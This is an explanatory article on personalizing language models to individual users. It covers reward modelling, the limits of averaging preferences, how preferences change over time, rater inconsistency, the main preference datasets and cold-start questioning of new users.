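# Personalizing language models from individual preference data, and keeping up as preferences change

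## What it means to personalize a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A model trained only on web text can continue a passage plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on preference data, which records what people chose, rated, stated or corrected, usually to produce a model that most people like. Personalization aims for answers that suit one particular person, based on that person's own choices, statements and history. Commercial products already do a version of this. According to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have a memory, which keeps information from past conversations and brings it into later ones.

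### How preference training works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same request and say which they prefer, a judgment called a pairwise comparison. Developers use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a number, higher for answers people would prefer. They then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to write answers that get high numbers, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

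Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects numbers to choices. Most developers use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers a to b is a's share of the two strengths, p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score R turns this into

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(R(a) − R(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

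The predicted chance that a person chooses one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this procedure as the canonical way to build a reward model. *RENEW* (2026), which uses the same formula to train models of how an environment behaves, credits the RLHF version to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues.

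The formula has a term for each answer and none for the person choosing.

### What averaging loses

Suppose 100 users make the same request, 60 of them want a short answer and 40 want a long one, and each makes one comparison. The reward model fits these comparisons best when it scores the short answer ln(60/40), or about 0.41, above the long one, because sigmoid(0.41) is 0.60, the share of users who chose short. A policy that simply maximizes this score gives everyone the short answer, including the 40 users who wanted a long one. A split of 99 to 1 would produce the same policy. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the score gap more precise.

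Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses the same proportions, with 60% of raters preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats. Gârbacea argues that this kind of training serves an "average user" who may not exist, and that the losses accumulate across traits. For example, if preferences for length, formality and technical depth each split 60 to 40 independently, a shared policy that follows the majority on each suits only about 22 in 100 users on all three.

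A compromise is not obviously better. A medium-length answer may be too long for the 60 and too thin for the 40.

Pooling votes also loses the difference between a divided group and an indifferent one. If 100 people were all close to indifferent and each picked the short answer six times in ten, their votes would look just like those of the 60 and the 40, and the reward model would learn the same gap of 0.41. Personalization would do almost nothing for the indifferent group, but it would help 40 people in the divided one. A developer needs several judgments from the same person to tell the two cases apart.

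Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem, which states that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over to RLHF. Even without the theorem, the 60/40 example is enough to make the case for personalization on qualities where people differ. Where people agree, averaging loses nothing, and pooling everyone's votes gives a better estimate than any one person's few votes could.

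### The personal objective

The obvious repair is to put the person into the reward. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, define a personal reward r(x, y, u), which measures how well answer y to request x satisfies user u. The goal is then one policy per user. For each u, the best policy is the one whose answers have the highest average r(x, y, u) over the requests that come in:

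π_u* = argmax over π_u of E[ r(x, y, u) ], with y drawn from π_u(· | x, u).

In the example, the short answer now has a high reward for 60 users and a low one for 40, and the policies together can give all 100 users the answer they prefer. This requires the system to know which answer each user prefers, and learning this is most of the difficulty of personalization.

Taken literally, the objective requires a separate model for each person. Nobody does this at scale, partly because it would take too much storage and computation. A model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a million private copies would take up 14 petabytes. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, say that complete copies require a prohibitive amount of computation. They describe the usual substitute, an adapter,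 which is a small set of extra weights for one user or group, added to an otherwise unchanged model. An adapter has less than 1% as many parameters as the full model, so adapters for a million users would take up less than 140 terabytes.

The other reason is that, as Xie and colleagues point out, one person's interactions are often too few for a system to learn anything meaningful. Developers therefore pool users who seem to share preferences. Much of what makes an answer good, such as correct grammar and accurate facts, is also the same for everybody, and relearning it from each person's few comparisons would be wasteful.

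A user profile is whatever the system stores about one user's preferences, whether as text, numbers or model weights. All users can share a single model and all its parameters, with the model reading each user's profile in its prompt and answering accordingly. Mathematically, this still counts as one policy per user, because the same request produces different answers depending on the profile.

### Serving, representing and imitating

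Two other lines of research use much the same data and methods as personalization, and are often called personalization too. The goal of one is to represent the diversity of a population, and the goal of the other is to imitate how a person writes or behaves.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the work on populations with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under what they call Overton pluralism, a good answer covers the positions that people actually support: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. Under steerable pluralism, the model must reason faithfully from a given condition, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers over many runs should match how residents split between the three positions, such as 50/30/20.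 Steerable pluralism comes closest to personalization, since the condition could be one user's stated view. But a model can pass all three tests without anyone checking whether the answer suited the person who asked.

A model can match a population's preferences and still serve individual users poorly. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer short answers and 40 prefer long ones. A model that gives everyone a short answer 60% of the time and a long one 40% of the time matches the population perfectly, but on an average request it pleases only 52 users (36 of the 60 and 16 of the 40). Always giving short answers would please 60. Guan and colleagues write the social preference that current training targets as the average of everyone's personal preferences. In this example that average is the 60/40 mixture, which cannot be used to identify who wanted which length. Wu and Bodhwani note that, conversely,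 predicting individual preferences accurately does not establish coverage of a population, since the individuals may be a narrow group.

Imitating a person is easy to mistake for personalization, because both start from the person's history. But someone who types terse, misspelled messages may well want full and careful replies. Xie and colleagues treat user modelling, which mostly means predicting a user's responses, as a separate research area from satisfying the user's preferences. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) likewise sets aside role-play, where a model mimics a character. The two goals sometimes coincide. In product recommendation, what people do is a strong clue to what they like, and a person who asks for an email in their own voice is asking for imitation. Researchers also rely on imitation to create simulated users, which are language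 models or formulas that stand in for people with assigned preferences, because feedback from real people is hard to collect at scale. Behaviour can still be a misleading guide to preferences, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) raises the problem of patterns that users exhibit but might not endorse if they thought about them.

Confusing these goals affects how one reads the evidence. Gârbacea argues that personalization works, citing gains of 15–30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a widely used benchmark. But Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, class LaMP as a test of whether a system can stand in for the user, and LaMP's metrics are accuracy, numerical error and word overlap with a reference text. Gains on LaMP are good evidence that a model has become better at predicting people, but much weaker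 evidence that those people would prefer its answers.

### How the surveys divide the field

The four surveys of personalization classify the same methods differently, which makes the literature confusing to newcomers. Liu and colleagues group methods by where information about the user enters: the input, the model's weights, or the training objective. Xie and colleagues group them by whether they act during training or at inference, when the model is producing an answer. They put user modelling in a separate category, for cases with no preference feedback to learn from. Guan and colleagues describe a cycle in which a system stores preferences in memory, uses them to generate and score answers, and updates both the memory and the policy based on feedback.

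Xu and colleagues write about agents, systems that answer questions and also carry out tasks with tools, and divide the work into profile, memory, planning and action. Planning and action extend personalization beyond the wording of an answer. For example, when no search result meets all of a user's requirements, a personalized agent should relax the one that user cares least about.

One technique can therefore appear under four different headings:

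| Technique | Liu and colleagues | Guan and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description of the user in the prompt | input | generation | inference time | profile |
| Adapter for one user | model | generation | training time | memory (inside the model) |
| Reward model for one user | objective | generation (as its scoring part) | mostly training time | profile |
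| Facts recalled from past conversations | input | memory | user modelling | memory |

The division by Liu and colleagues is probably the most practical place for a system builder to start, because it corresponds to what the builder can access. A builder without access to a model's weights is mostly limited to changing the input. The cycle that Guan and colleagues describe is more useful for spotting missing parts, such as when a product stores preferences but never revises them.

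### Where change fits in

The personal reward r(x, y, u) has no term for time, so it can represent a context switch but not a preference change. In a context switch, a user has two preferences that both remain valid, each in its own situation. For example, a user may want short answers at work and long ones at home, and the reward can represent both if the request x reveals which situation it comes from. In a preference change, a new preference lastingly replaces the old one. If that happens between March and June, the same answer to the same request from the same user should get a different score in June, but a fixed function of x, y and u gives it the same score.

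Xie and colleagues acknowledge that one person may want different things at different times, but the methods they review mostly learn from a fixed batch of past data or from preferences the user states outright. They leave learning during use, and across several conversations, largely to future research. Liu and colleagues also discuss changing preferences only briefly. They criticize shared adapters with a fixed configuration for adapting poorly to shifts in preference, and they list "lifelong updating" as a future direction. The challenge there is to learn new information about a user without catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier learning when it trains on something new.

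Guan and colleagues describe a cycle that goes further, because it includes revising the stored preferences. But their review shows that researchers had built little of this by March 2025. Most studies assumed that a user's explicit preferences stay constant across contexts and answers, and the benchmarks had no protocol for testing whether a system can handle changes in preferences.

By February 2026, Xu and colleagues could describe memory systems that decide, for each new piece of information, whether to add it, update an old entry, delete one or do nothing. They also list a metric called selective forgetting, which measures whether a system revises or removes stored information once the user contradicts it. They separate behavioural preferences, such as tone and reasoning style, from topical ones, such as interests and opinions, and say the behavioural ones are often stable across tasks.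 A preference that is stable across tasks may still change over months. They call static personalization "fundamentally inadequate". However, *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for preferences that evolve over long histories, notes that models and benchmarks still commonly represent preferences as fixed traits.

Part of the difficulty is how few judgments the data may contain from each person. Wu and Bodhwani note that repeated observations make it possible to separate disagreement between people from change within one person. This is impossible with a single judgment per person, and even two may not be enough. A user who picked the long answer in March and the short one in June may have changed their mind, been in more of a hurry the second time, or clicked without much thought on one of the two occasions.

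## How long a person's preferences last

People often answer the same question differently at different times, and a system that learns from their answers has to work out why. The change may be noise, where the user wants the same thing as before but clicked carelessly, misread an answer or barely cared which one to pick. The user may have switched contexts, for example from work to home. Their taste may have shifted gradually over many interactions, which is called preference drift. Or an event such as a new job may have replaced the old preference with a new one.

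How a system should respond to an apparent change in preference depends on the cause. It should average out noise, keep both preferences when the user has switched contexts, give older evidence less weight when preferences drift, and stop acting on an old preference when an event has changed it. A system that treats noise as change will keep rewriting its profile of a user whose preferences have stayed the same.

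It helps to think of a rating as a sum:

rating = level at time t + effect of the situation + noise

*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) uses a version of this formula in which the level is constant. This version comes from latent state-trait theory, a branch of personality research that separates what is stable in a person from what a situation brings out. If the level can vary over time, the formula also covers drift, which moves the level in small steps, and events, each of which moves it in one large step. A single answer shows only the sum of the parts, so separating them takes repeated answers, in which each cause leaves a different pattern.

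| Cause | Pattern in repeated answers | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Disagreement is as common after three days as after three months | The same question twice within a few days |
| Context switch | Answers agree within a situation and differ between situations, in both directions | Several answers from each situation, with the situation recorded |
| Preference drift | Agreement falls steadily as the gap between answers grows | Many repeats over months |
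| Replacement after an event | Answers agree before the event and agree after it, but not across it | Repeats on both sides of the event, and over similar periods with no event |

### How often people contradict themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer answers that draw on their stored personal information, includes a repeat test. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs of answers without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

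These figures imply an error rate for single judgments. Suppose each judgment has a chance e of coming out opposite to what the person really prefers. Two judgments agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68, which gives e = 0.2.

Even a perfect predictor of people's real preferences would therefore match only about 80% of their single judgments. The same calculation gives an error rate of about 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones.

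An "error" here may reflect a weak preference rather than a mistake. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a person who picks one answer 80% of the time scores it 1.39 higher than the other, because sigmoid(1.39) is 0.80. Someone close to indifferent will often contradict themselves without being careless. A repeat test can therefore distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. People with firm but opposite preferences would nearly always repeat their own earlier choices, whereas people who each pick the short answer six times in ten would do so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

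The 80% ceiling assumes that every comparison has the same error rate and that the two errors are independent. Either assumption could be wrong. Uneven error rates would lower the ceiling. In the extreme case, 64% of the judgments would be coin flips and the rest perfectly stable, which would also produce 68% agreement but put the ceiling at 68%. If participants remembered some of their earlier choices, that would have inflated their agreement with themselves, and the real ceiling would be lower.

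Ties have the opposite effect, because participants could answer "about the same", and a tie on the second occasion would count as a disagreement. In the main study, 18% of judgments were ties. If the repeats had a similar share, about 13 of the 75 would have been ties, agreement among the rest would have been about 82%, and e would have been only 0.1.

The sample is also tiny. Chance alone gives the 68% a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 79%, which puts the ceiling between 69% and 88%. The real uncertainty is larger because only ten people supplied the comparisons. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The 80% figure is a rough guide until someone repeats the test with more people.

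*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its reward model predicts 72.8% of strong preferences, and describes this as approaching the 73.9% test-retest agreement. But the ceiling on accuracy is higher than test-retest agreement, because accuracy compares a prediction with one noisy judgment rather than comparing two noisy judgments with each other. With an error rate of 15% per judgment, the ceiling for strong preferences is about 85%, so the model had roughly 12 points left to gain.

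With this much noise, a single reversal is also weak evidence of change. Suppose that one preference in ten really changes between March and June, and that e = 0.2. If the user picked the long answer in March and the short one in June, the probability of a real change rises from 10% to only 19%. Two long choices in March followed by two short ones in June would raise it to 47%, and three of each to 78%. These numbers assume independent errors, so three choices made within a minute would be weaker evidence than three made on different days.

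### Answers without a settled preference

The calculation above assumes that each person has a preference, whether or not their answer reflects it. Two older lines of research give reasons to doubt this. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers correlated only weakly on several issues. Many of them seemed to have no opinion to measure. Survey researchers call answers given without a real opinion non-attitudes, and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

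The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments that support this, people may choose A over B and then rate B higher when scoring them separately, and they respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality".

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply both ideas to the data used for preference training. They argue that developers should check that a person has stable preferences before personalizing a reward model to them. Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' answers. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges where the same person had rated both, and in 136 of these pairs (19.9%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. For the median rater the share was 56%, so the raters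 who contributed most of the pairs must have been more consistent than the rest.

In 44 of the 136 cases, the request, the answer and the model were all exactly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four classes:

| Class | Cases | Example from PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
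| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the request got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of 44 cases selected because their scores differed by 15 points or more, so it does not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The table omits the number of identical exchanges that people rated consistently, so it gives no test-retest agreement for PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues class a case as a non-attitude when they judge that the exchange offers no plausible basis for a preference, but a careless rater could also have produced the three scores for "Hello". They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks.

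The constructed preferences matter most for personalization. A person may find the reply about Kanye balanced on a day when they want fairness and evasive on a day when they want an opinion. If a system can observe what brought one consideration to mind, such as the preceding conversation, it can treat the difference as a context switch. Otherwise it cannot distinguish the difference from noise.

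Wording can have the same effect. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, and some of the requests differed only in wording. For those requests, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

Such inconsistencies did not cancel out across the many raters in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

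This remedy doesn't work for personalization, since a developer cannot filter out the user. The developer can only give less weight to judgments that the user does not repeat, which requires asking some questions twice. Demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters, so a developer cannot use them to predict how reliable a user's answers will be.

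Repeated questions can't detect when people consistently interpret the same term differently. Two people may both rate "helpfulness" consistently while one takes it to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive. This is a serious problem for pooled data, but it is mostly harmless for a reward model fitted to one person, because the model should predict that person's own reading.

### Passing states and stable traits

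If people behave very differently from one situation to the next, a single fixed profile will often be wrong even when the person hasn't changed. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much people vary in this way. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different discussion community, and had a language model score every post on 26 psychological scales, such as neuroticism and appetite for risk. They reported that 74% of the variation in scores was between posts by the same person and 26% was between different people, and concluded that passing states outweigh stable traits. *HorizonBench* cites this result as a reason to model preferences as changing.

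The result does not support that conclusion, because with three posts per person the calculation gives about 25% even if people do not differ at all. The average of three random scores varies from person to person, with one third of the variance of a single score. Counting this variation as a real difference between people gives a between-person share of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%. The published estimates for individual scales run from 25% to 31%. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that their design inflates the figure and call 26% a likely upper bound. When Harry and Feng corrected for the bias in the same data, the share for five major personality traits fell to about 1%.

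Measurement error is a more likely explanation for the 1% figure than Reddit users showing almost no lasting personality in their posts. The calculation groups together everything that is not stable, so the other 99% contains both real effects of the situation and scoring mistakes. Harry and colleagues scored every post by two methods, and the two scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06.

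Harry and colleagues also grouped the posts into six psychological types. Only 5.3% of users had all three posts in one type, while 50.7% had posts in three different types. They read this as evidence that people present themselves differently in different places, but assigning posts at random to six equal groups would give similar figures, 2.8% and 55.6%.

Situations did have some effect. Both methods scored posts in a community about suicide higher on neuroticism than posts in a general one. But the overall size of such effects can't be estimated from these data, because separating the effect of a situation from error requires at least two observations of the same person in the same situation, and each person's posts come from three different communities.

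Better evidence comes from psychologists who record people's behaviour repeatedly in daily life. Harry and colleagues report that in such studies, differences between people typically account for 20% to 40% of the variation in personality-related behaviour. That would make a single observation a poor guide to a person, but a stable profile can still be useful. If stable differences account for 30% of the variation in single observations, they account for 81% of the variation in averages of ten. A system can therefore estimate a user's usual preference fairly well from ten relevant choices and still be wrong about what the user wants on a particular occasion.

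Simulated users can be more consistent across situations than real people. Harry and Feng gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 a fixed description of each Reddit user and had it rate itself as that person in different communities. Differences between the simulated people accounted for 91% of the variation in ratings, or 80% when the prompt also mentioned the community. The 1% figure for real users is too distorted by scoring error to be a fair comparison, but 91% is also far above the 20% to 40% typical of studies of real behaviour. A personalization method that learns quickly from simulated users like these may have had an unrealistically easy task.

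These studies examine personality as people express it, and participants in them never chose between two answers from an assistant. Someone can be anxious in one setting and calm in another, yet want concise replies in both.

### Thirteen weeks of ratings

*HorizonBench*, which mainly tests whether models can detect changed preferences, also includes data on how real people's preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people filled in seven surveys, about two weeks apart. Each time, they rated the same 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, about things like spicy food, crowds, risk and planning. They also named something new they planned to do before the next survey, picked six preferences it could change, and rated those too. In the next survey, they reported whether they had done it and rated those six preferences again.

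The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had taken place or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition (95% interval 13.2% to 21.9%). Ratings that moved by at least three points moved by 3.64 points on average.

The result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Ratings moved by at least | Share of events | Ratings that moved, per counted event | Average move | Share expected from uniform noise |
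|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 | 80% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 | 70% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 | 17.5% (set to match) |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 | 2% |

One could therefore say either that most planned events change people's preferences or that very few do. The three-point threshold is reasonable for large changes because it is the distance from the neutral midpoint to either end of the scale. But the count leaves out events that moved all six preferences and events that moved only one, which may be the most common kind. *HorizonBench* uses this definition because changes in its simulated users affect two to five preferences at a time. A developer who wants to know how often a single stored preference goes out of date needs a different number.

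A more serious problem is that the estimate has no comparison with periods in which nothing happened, and people's ratings also change because of noise. The last column of the table assumes that events have no effect and that every rating contains bell-shaped noise of the same size. Under these assumptions, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points could produce the entire 17.5%.

But noise of that kind does not fit the other thresholds. It would give 70% at two points, where the observed share is 45.7%, and about 2% at four points, where the observed share is 6.6%. Most ratings moved less than they would under such noise, and a few moved a long way. Either real changes in a minority of preferences or a minority of careless participants would produce this pattern, and the threshold table does not have enough information to distinguish them.

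The dataset would allow a better test, because participants also reported events that were postponed or cancelled, which the published estimate leaves out. These cases could serve as a comparison group. Participants rated six preferences that they expected an event to affect and rated them again two weeks later, but the event did not take place. If large moves were nearly as common in this group, the events would explain little. The comparison would be imperfect, because whatever caused a cancellation, such as an illness, might also change what someone wants.

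The estimate also covers only two weeks. A shift in a rating counts as a preference change only if it lasts, and a rating that jumps after a holiday may return to its old value a month later. Later surveys kept asking about the preferences tied to earlier events, so the data could show how many of the shifts lasted.

The participants were unusual in that 139 of the 160 (86.9%) worked in data annotation or AI training, and all but one were between 18 and 39. People who rate things for a living may rate more consistently than others, or more quickly and less carefully. The study also covered only events that people had planned, and participants picked the preferences they thought each event might affect. A bereavement or a sudden job loss could have much larger effects, while preferences unconnected to an event should change less.

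### Measuring drift, and whether people foresee it

Gradual drift is harder to study than change after an event, because there is no date around which to compare answers. The 52 preferences that participants rated in every survey are well suited to studying drift, and they account for up to 58,240 of the dataset's 83,024 ratings. But *HorizonBench* bases its published estimate only on the ratings tied to events.

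A simple analysis could separate drift from noise. Suppose each rating contains noise with variance σ², and the underlying preference moves between one survey and the next by a random amount with variance δ². The average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, g surveys apart, is then

2σ² + gδ².

Noise contributes the same amount at every gap, while drift adds more as the gap grows. With σ² = 0.5 and δ² = 0.1, for example, the average squared difference would rise from 1.1 between consecutive surveys to 1.6 between the first and the last, whereas with no drift it would stay at 1.0. Sudden replacements would also make it rise, but they would appear in individual records as a few large jumps rather than many small moves. The three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has only one gap, so it cannot be used to separate drift from noise in this way. Its advantage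 is that it asked about an assistant's answers, whereas the 13-week study asked about life in general. Neither study can be used to calculate how many months a preference for short answers usually lasts.

Participants in the 13-week study also predicted their own future ratings. At the first survey, they forecast how they would rate each of the 52 items at two-week intervals over the next twelve weeks, and they made new forecasts at later surveys. These forecasts allow a test of projection bias, which the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described in 2003. People with this bias underestimate how much their tastes will change, so their forecasts should change less over time than their later ratings do. *HorizonBench* proposes this test but reports no result.

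This test would have to allow for noise. Ratings vary from survey to survey even when a preference is stable, and a sensible forecast leaves that variation out, so forecasts would show too little change even if people predicted their own preferences perfectly. A fairer test would measure whether people underestimate the change that remains after subtracting the noise. If people foresee their own changes well, an assistant could ask a user in advance what a new job or a move will alter; otherwise, it would have to ask again afterwards.

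## Collecting preference data from one person

A system can learn a user's preferences only from what the user says or does. The five main kinds of evidence are stated wishes, choices between two answers, ratings, edits and corrections, and ordinary behaviour such as rephrasing a request or leaving. They differ in how much effort they take and in how many ways they can be interpreted.

### What each kind of evidence reveals

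A user who writes "keep answers short" conveys in one sentence what might otherwise take dozens of comparisons to learn. But people state preferences in the abstract, and they may react differently to actual answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected both stated preferences and reactions to answers from the same people. Participants first scored how important various qualities were to them in an AI model. After each conversation, they rated how well the model's answer had done on those qualities and how much each quality had mattered in their choice. These ratings correlated only weakly with the earlier scores.

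This could happen even if people accurately report what they want, because someone who values creativity may have asked a factual question, where creativity hardly mattered. Some stated wishes also do little to distinguish people. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged 86 to 89 out of 100 for importance, whereas opinions varied widely on whether a model should reflect the user's values (average 54, standard deviation 26).

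Users can choose between two answers without having to describe their preferences. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Missing Coefficients* that users may find choosing easier than putting numerical weights on qualities. But each choice gives little information, and only about qualities on which the two answers differ. If the two answers in every pair are equally formal, even a thousand choices will not directly show how much formality the user wants.

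Ratings show how strongly a person prefers one response to another, as well as which one they prefer. A developer can turn ratings of four responses into six pairwise comparisons, but cannot recover the ratings from the comparisons. However, rating takes more thought than comparing, and ratings are noisier and harder to compare between people, since one person's 70 may be another's 90.

When a user edits an answer, the system gets a comparison without asking for one, because the user has replaced the model's version with a better one. The edit also shows where the problem was, such as in a last paragraph that the user deleted. However, people fix only what is worth their time, so an unedited answer may be merely tolerable, and many edits correct facts rather than style. A spoken or typed correction, such as "less jargon, please", takes less work than an edit and often includes the reason.

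A product can record a great deal of a user's behaviour without any effort from the user, but behaviour is the most ambiguous evidence of preference. A user may rephrase a request because the answer was bad or because the request was badly worded, and a user who leaves may have finished or given up. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers preferences from a user's successive choices and skips turns that give no reliable evidence of preference, such as greetings, typos and clarifications.

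*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that people viewed systems that ask for judgments or stated preferences more favourably than systems that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

The main constraint on collecting ratings from one person is that person's time. PRISM participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which comes to £10.50 each for a survey and about 46 ratings. At that rate, a thousand ratings from one person would cost about £230 and take more than 25 hours.

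### The main datasets

PRISM is the best-known collection of individual preferences over models' answers. In November and December 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in its survey, and most went on to talk with language models, 21 of which were included in the study. PRISM asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening request, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at a time. The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings.

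Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not dominate the ratings. PRISM therefore can't show who wants long answers. Participants also wrote their own requests, so two people's ratings may differ because they discussed different things. Each person's record is also short. *HyperTrace*, which replays PRISM as a stream of feedback, reports 1,396 users with about 19 turns each, and only 621 with more than 20.

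*PRISM-X* brought back 530 of these people two years later. Each person talked with four models side by side on four subjects, then ranked the models, rated them and said what they would pay for each. This produced 8,473 conversations and more than 67,800 judgments, about 128 per person, from sessions averaging 52 minutes.

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) and *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) use records that people had already produced for other reasons. *LaMP* has seven tasks. In three, a model predicts a person's decision: which of two papers a researcher cited, which of 15 tags a viewer gave a film, or how many stars a reviewer gave a product. In the other four, it writes a headline, a paper title, an email subject line or a tweet as that person would. *LongLaMP* extends the writing tasks to whole emails, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts.

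LaMP and LongLaMP both contain long histories, partly because people with short ones were excluded. For example, Salemi and colleagues kept only researchers with at least 50 papers and Amazon customers with at least 100 reviews. Both benchmarks mainly test imitation.

PersonalLLM contains no human judgments of its answers. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended requests with eight good answers to each, and had ten existing reward models score every answer. A simulated user i is a set of ten weights, and that user's score for an answer is the weighted sum

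R_i(x, y) = w_i1 · RM_1(x, y) + … + w_i10 · RM_10(x, y).

Drawing new weights creates a new user, so a developer can have as many users as needed.

Two newer collections exist mainly to check simulated users against real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) contains 909 annotated conversations in which people used a model for maths tutoring or document writing. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. These participants followed assigned goals, so their conversations show how people talk to an agent but not what they personally want from one.

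Studying preference change requires dates and repeated items, and few datasets have both:

| Dataset | People | Size | Dates | Same item judged again by the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 68,371 ratings | One month in 2023 | By accident only |
| PRISM-X | 530 of the same people | over 67,800 judgments | Two years after PRISM | Stated preferences, but not the original answers |
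| LaMP | Authors, reviewers and film taggers | about 71,000 training examples | Items in time order | No |
| LongLaMP | Authors, reviewers and Reddit users | about 43,000 training examples | Time order in three of four tasks | No |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated, any number | 83,216 answers | None | Always gives the same score |

(The LaMP and LongLaMP sizes are for the versions that test models on new users.)

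Dated preference data cannot show why a person's responses changed unless the person responds to the same items more than once. If a customer's reviews get shorter over three years, the customer may have come to prefer brevity or may have started buying simpler products. *PRISM-X* allows a comparison of people's stated preferences two years apart, but two measurements that far apart cannot separate change from noise.

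The 13-week survey in *HorizonBench* and the three-day repeat test each provide only part of the data needed. A suitable dataset would have the same people judge the same answers after a few days and again after several months, and would record the situation each time.

### Questioning a new user

A new user has no history, which is called the cold-start problem. Asking about everything would be tedious, and most of the questions would be wasted. In the experiments in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated users cared on average about only two to four of the 15 qualities of an answer that the system could ask about. If three of the 15 matter, five random questions find one of them on average.

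The CAPE system does most of its learning before it questions a new user. It uses other users' complete preference profiles to learn which preferences tend to occur together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. One answer from a new user therefore also changes the system's estimates of preferences it never asks about.

In one version of CAPE, each user belongs to one of several types. The system starts with a probability for each type and updates it after every answer using Bayes' rule:

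new P(type) ∝ P(this answer | type) × old P(type).

It can then choose the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user. This uncertainty is measured in bits, with 1 bit for two equally likely user types and 2 bits for four.

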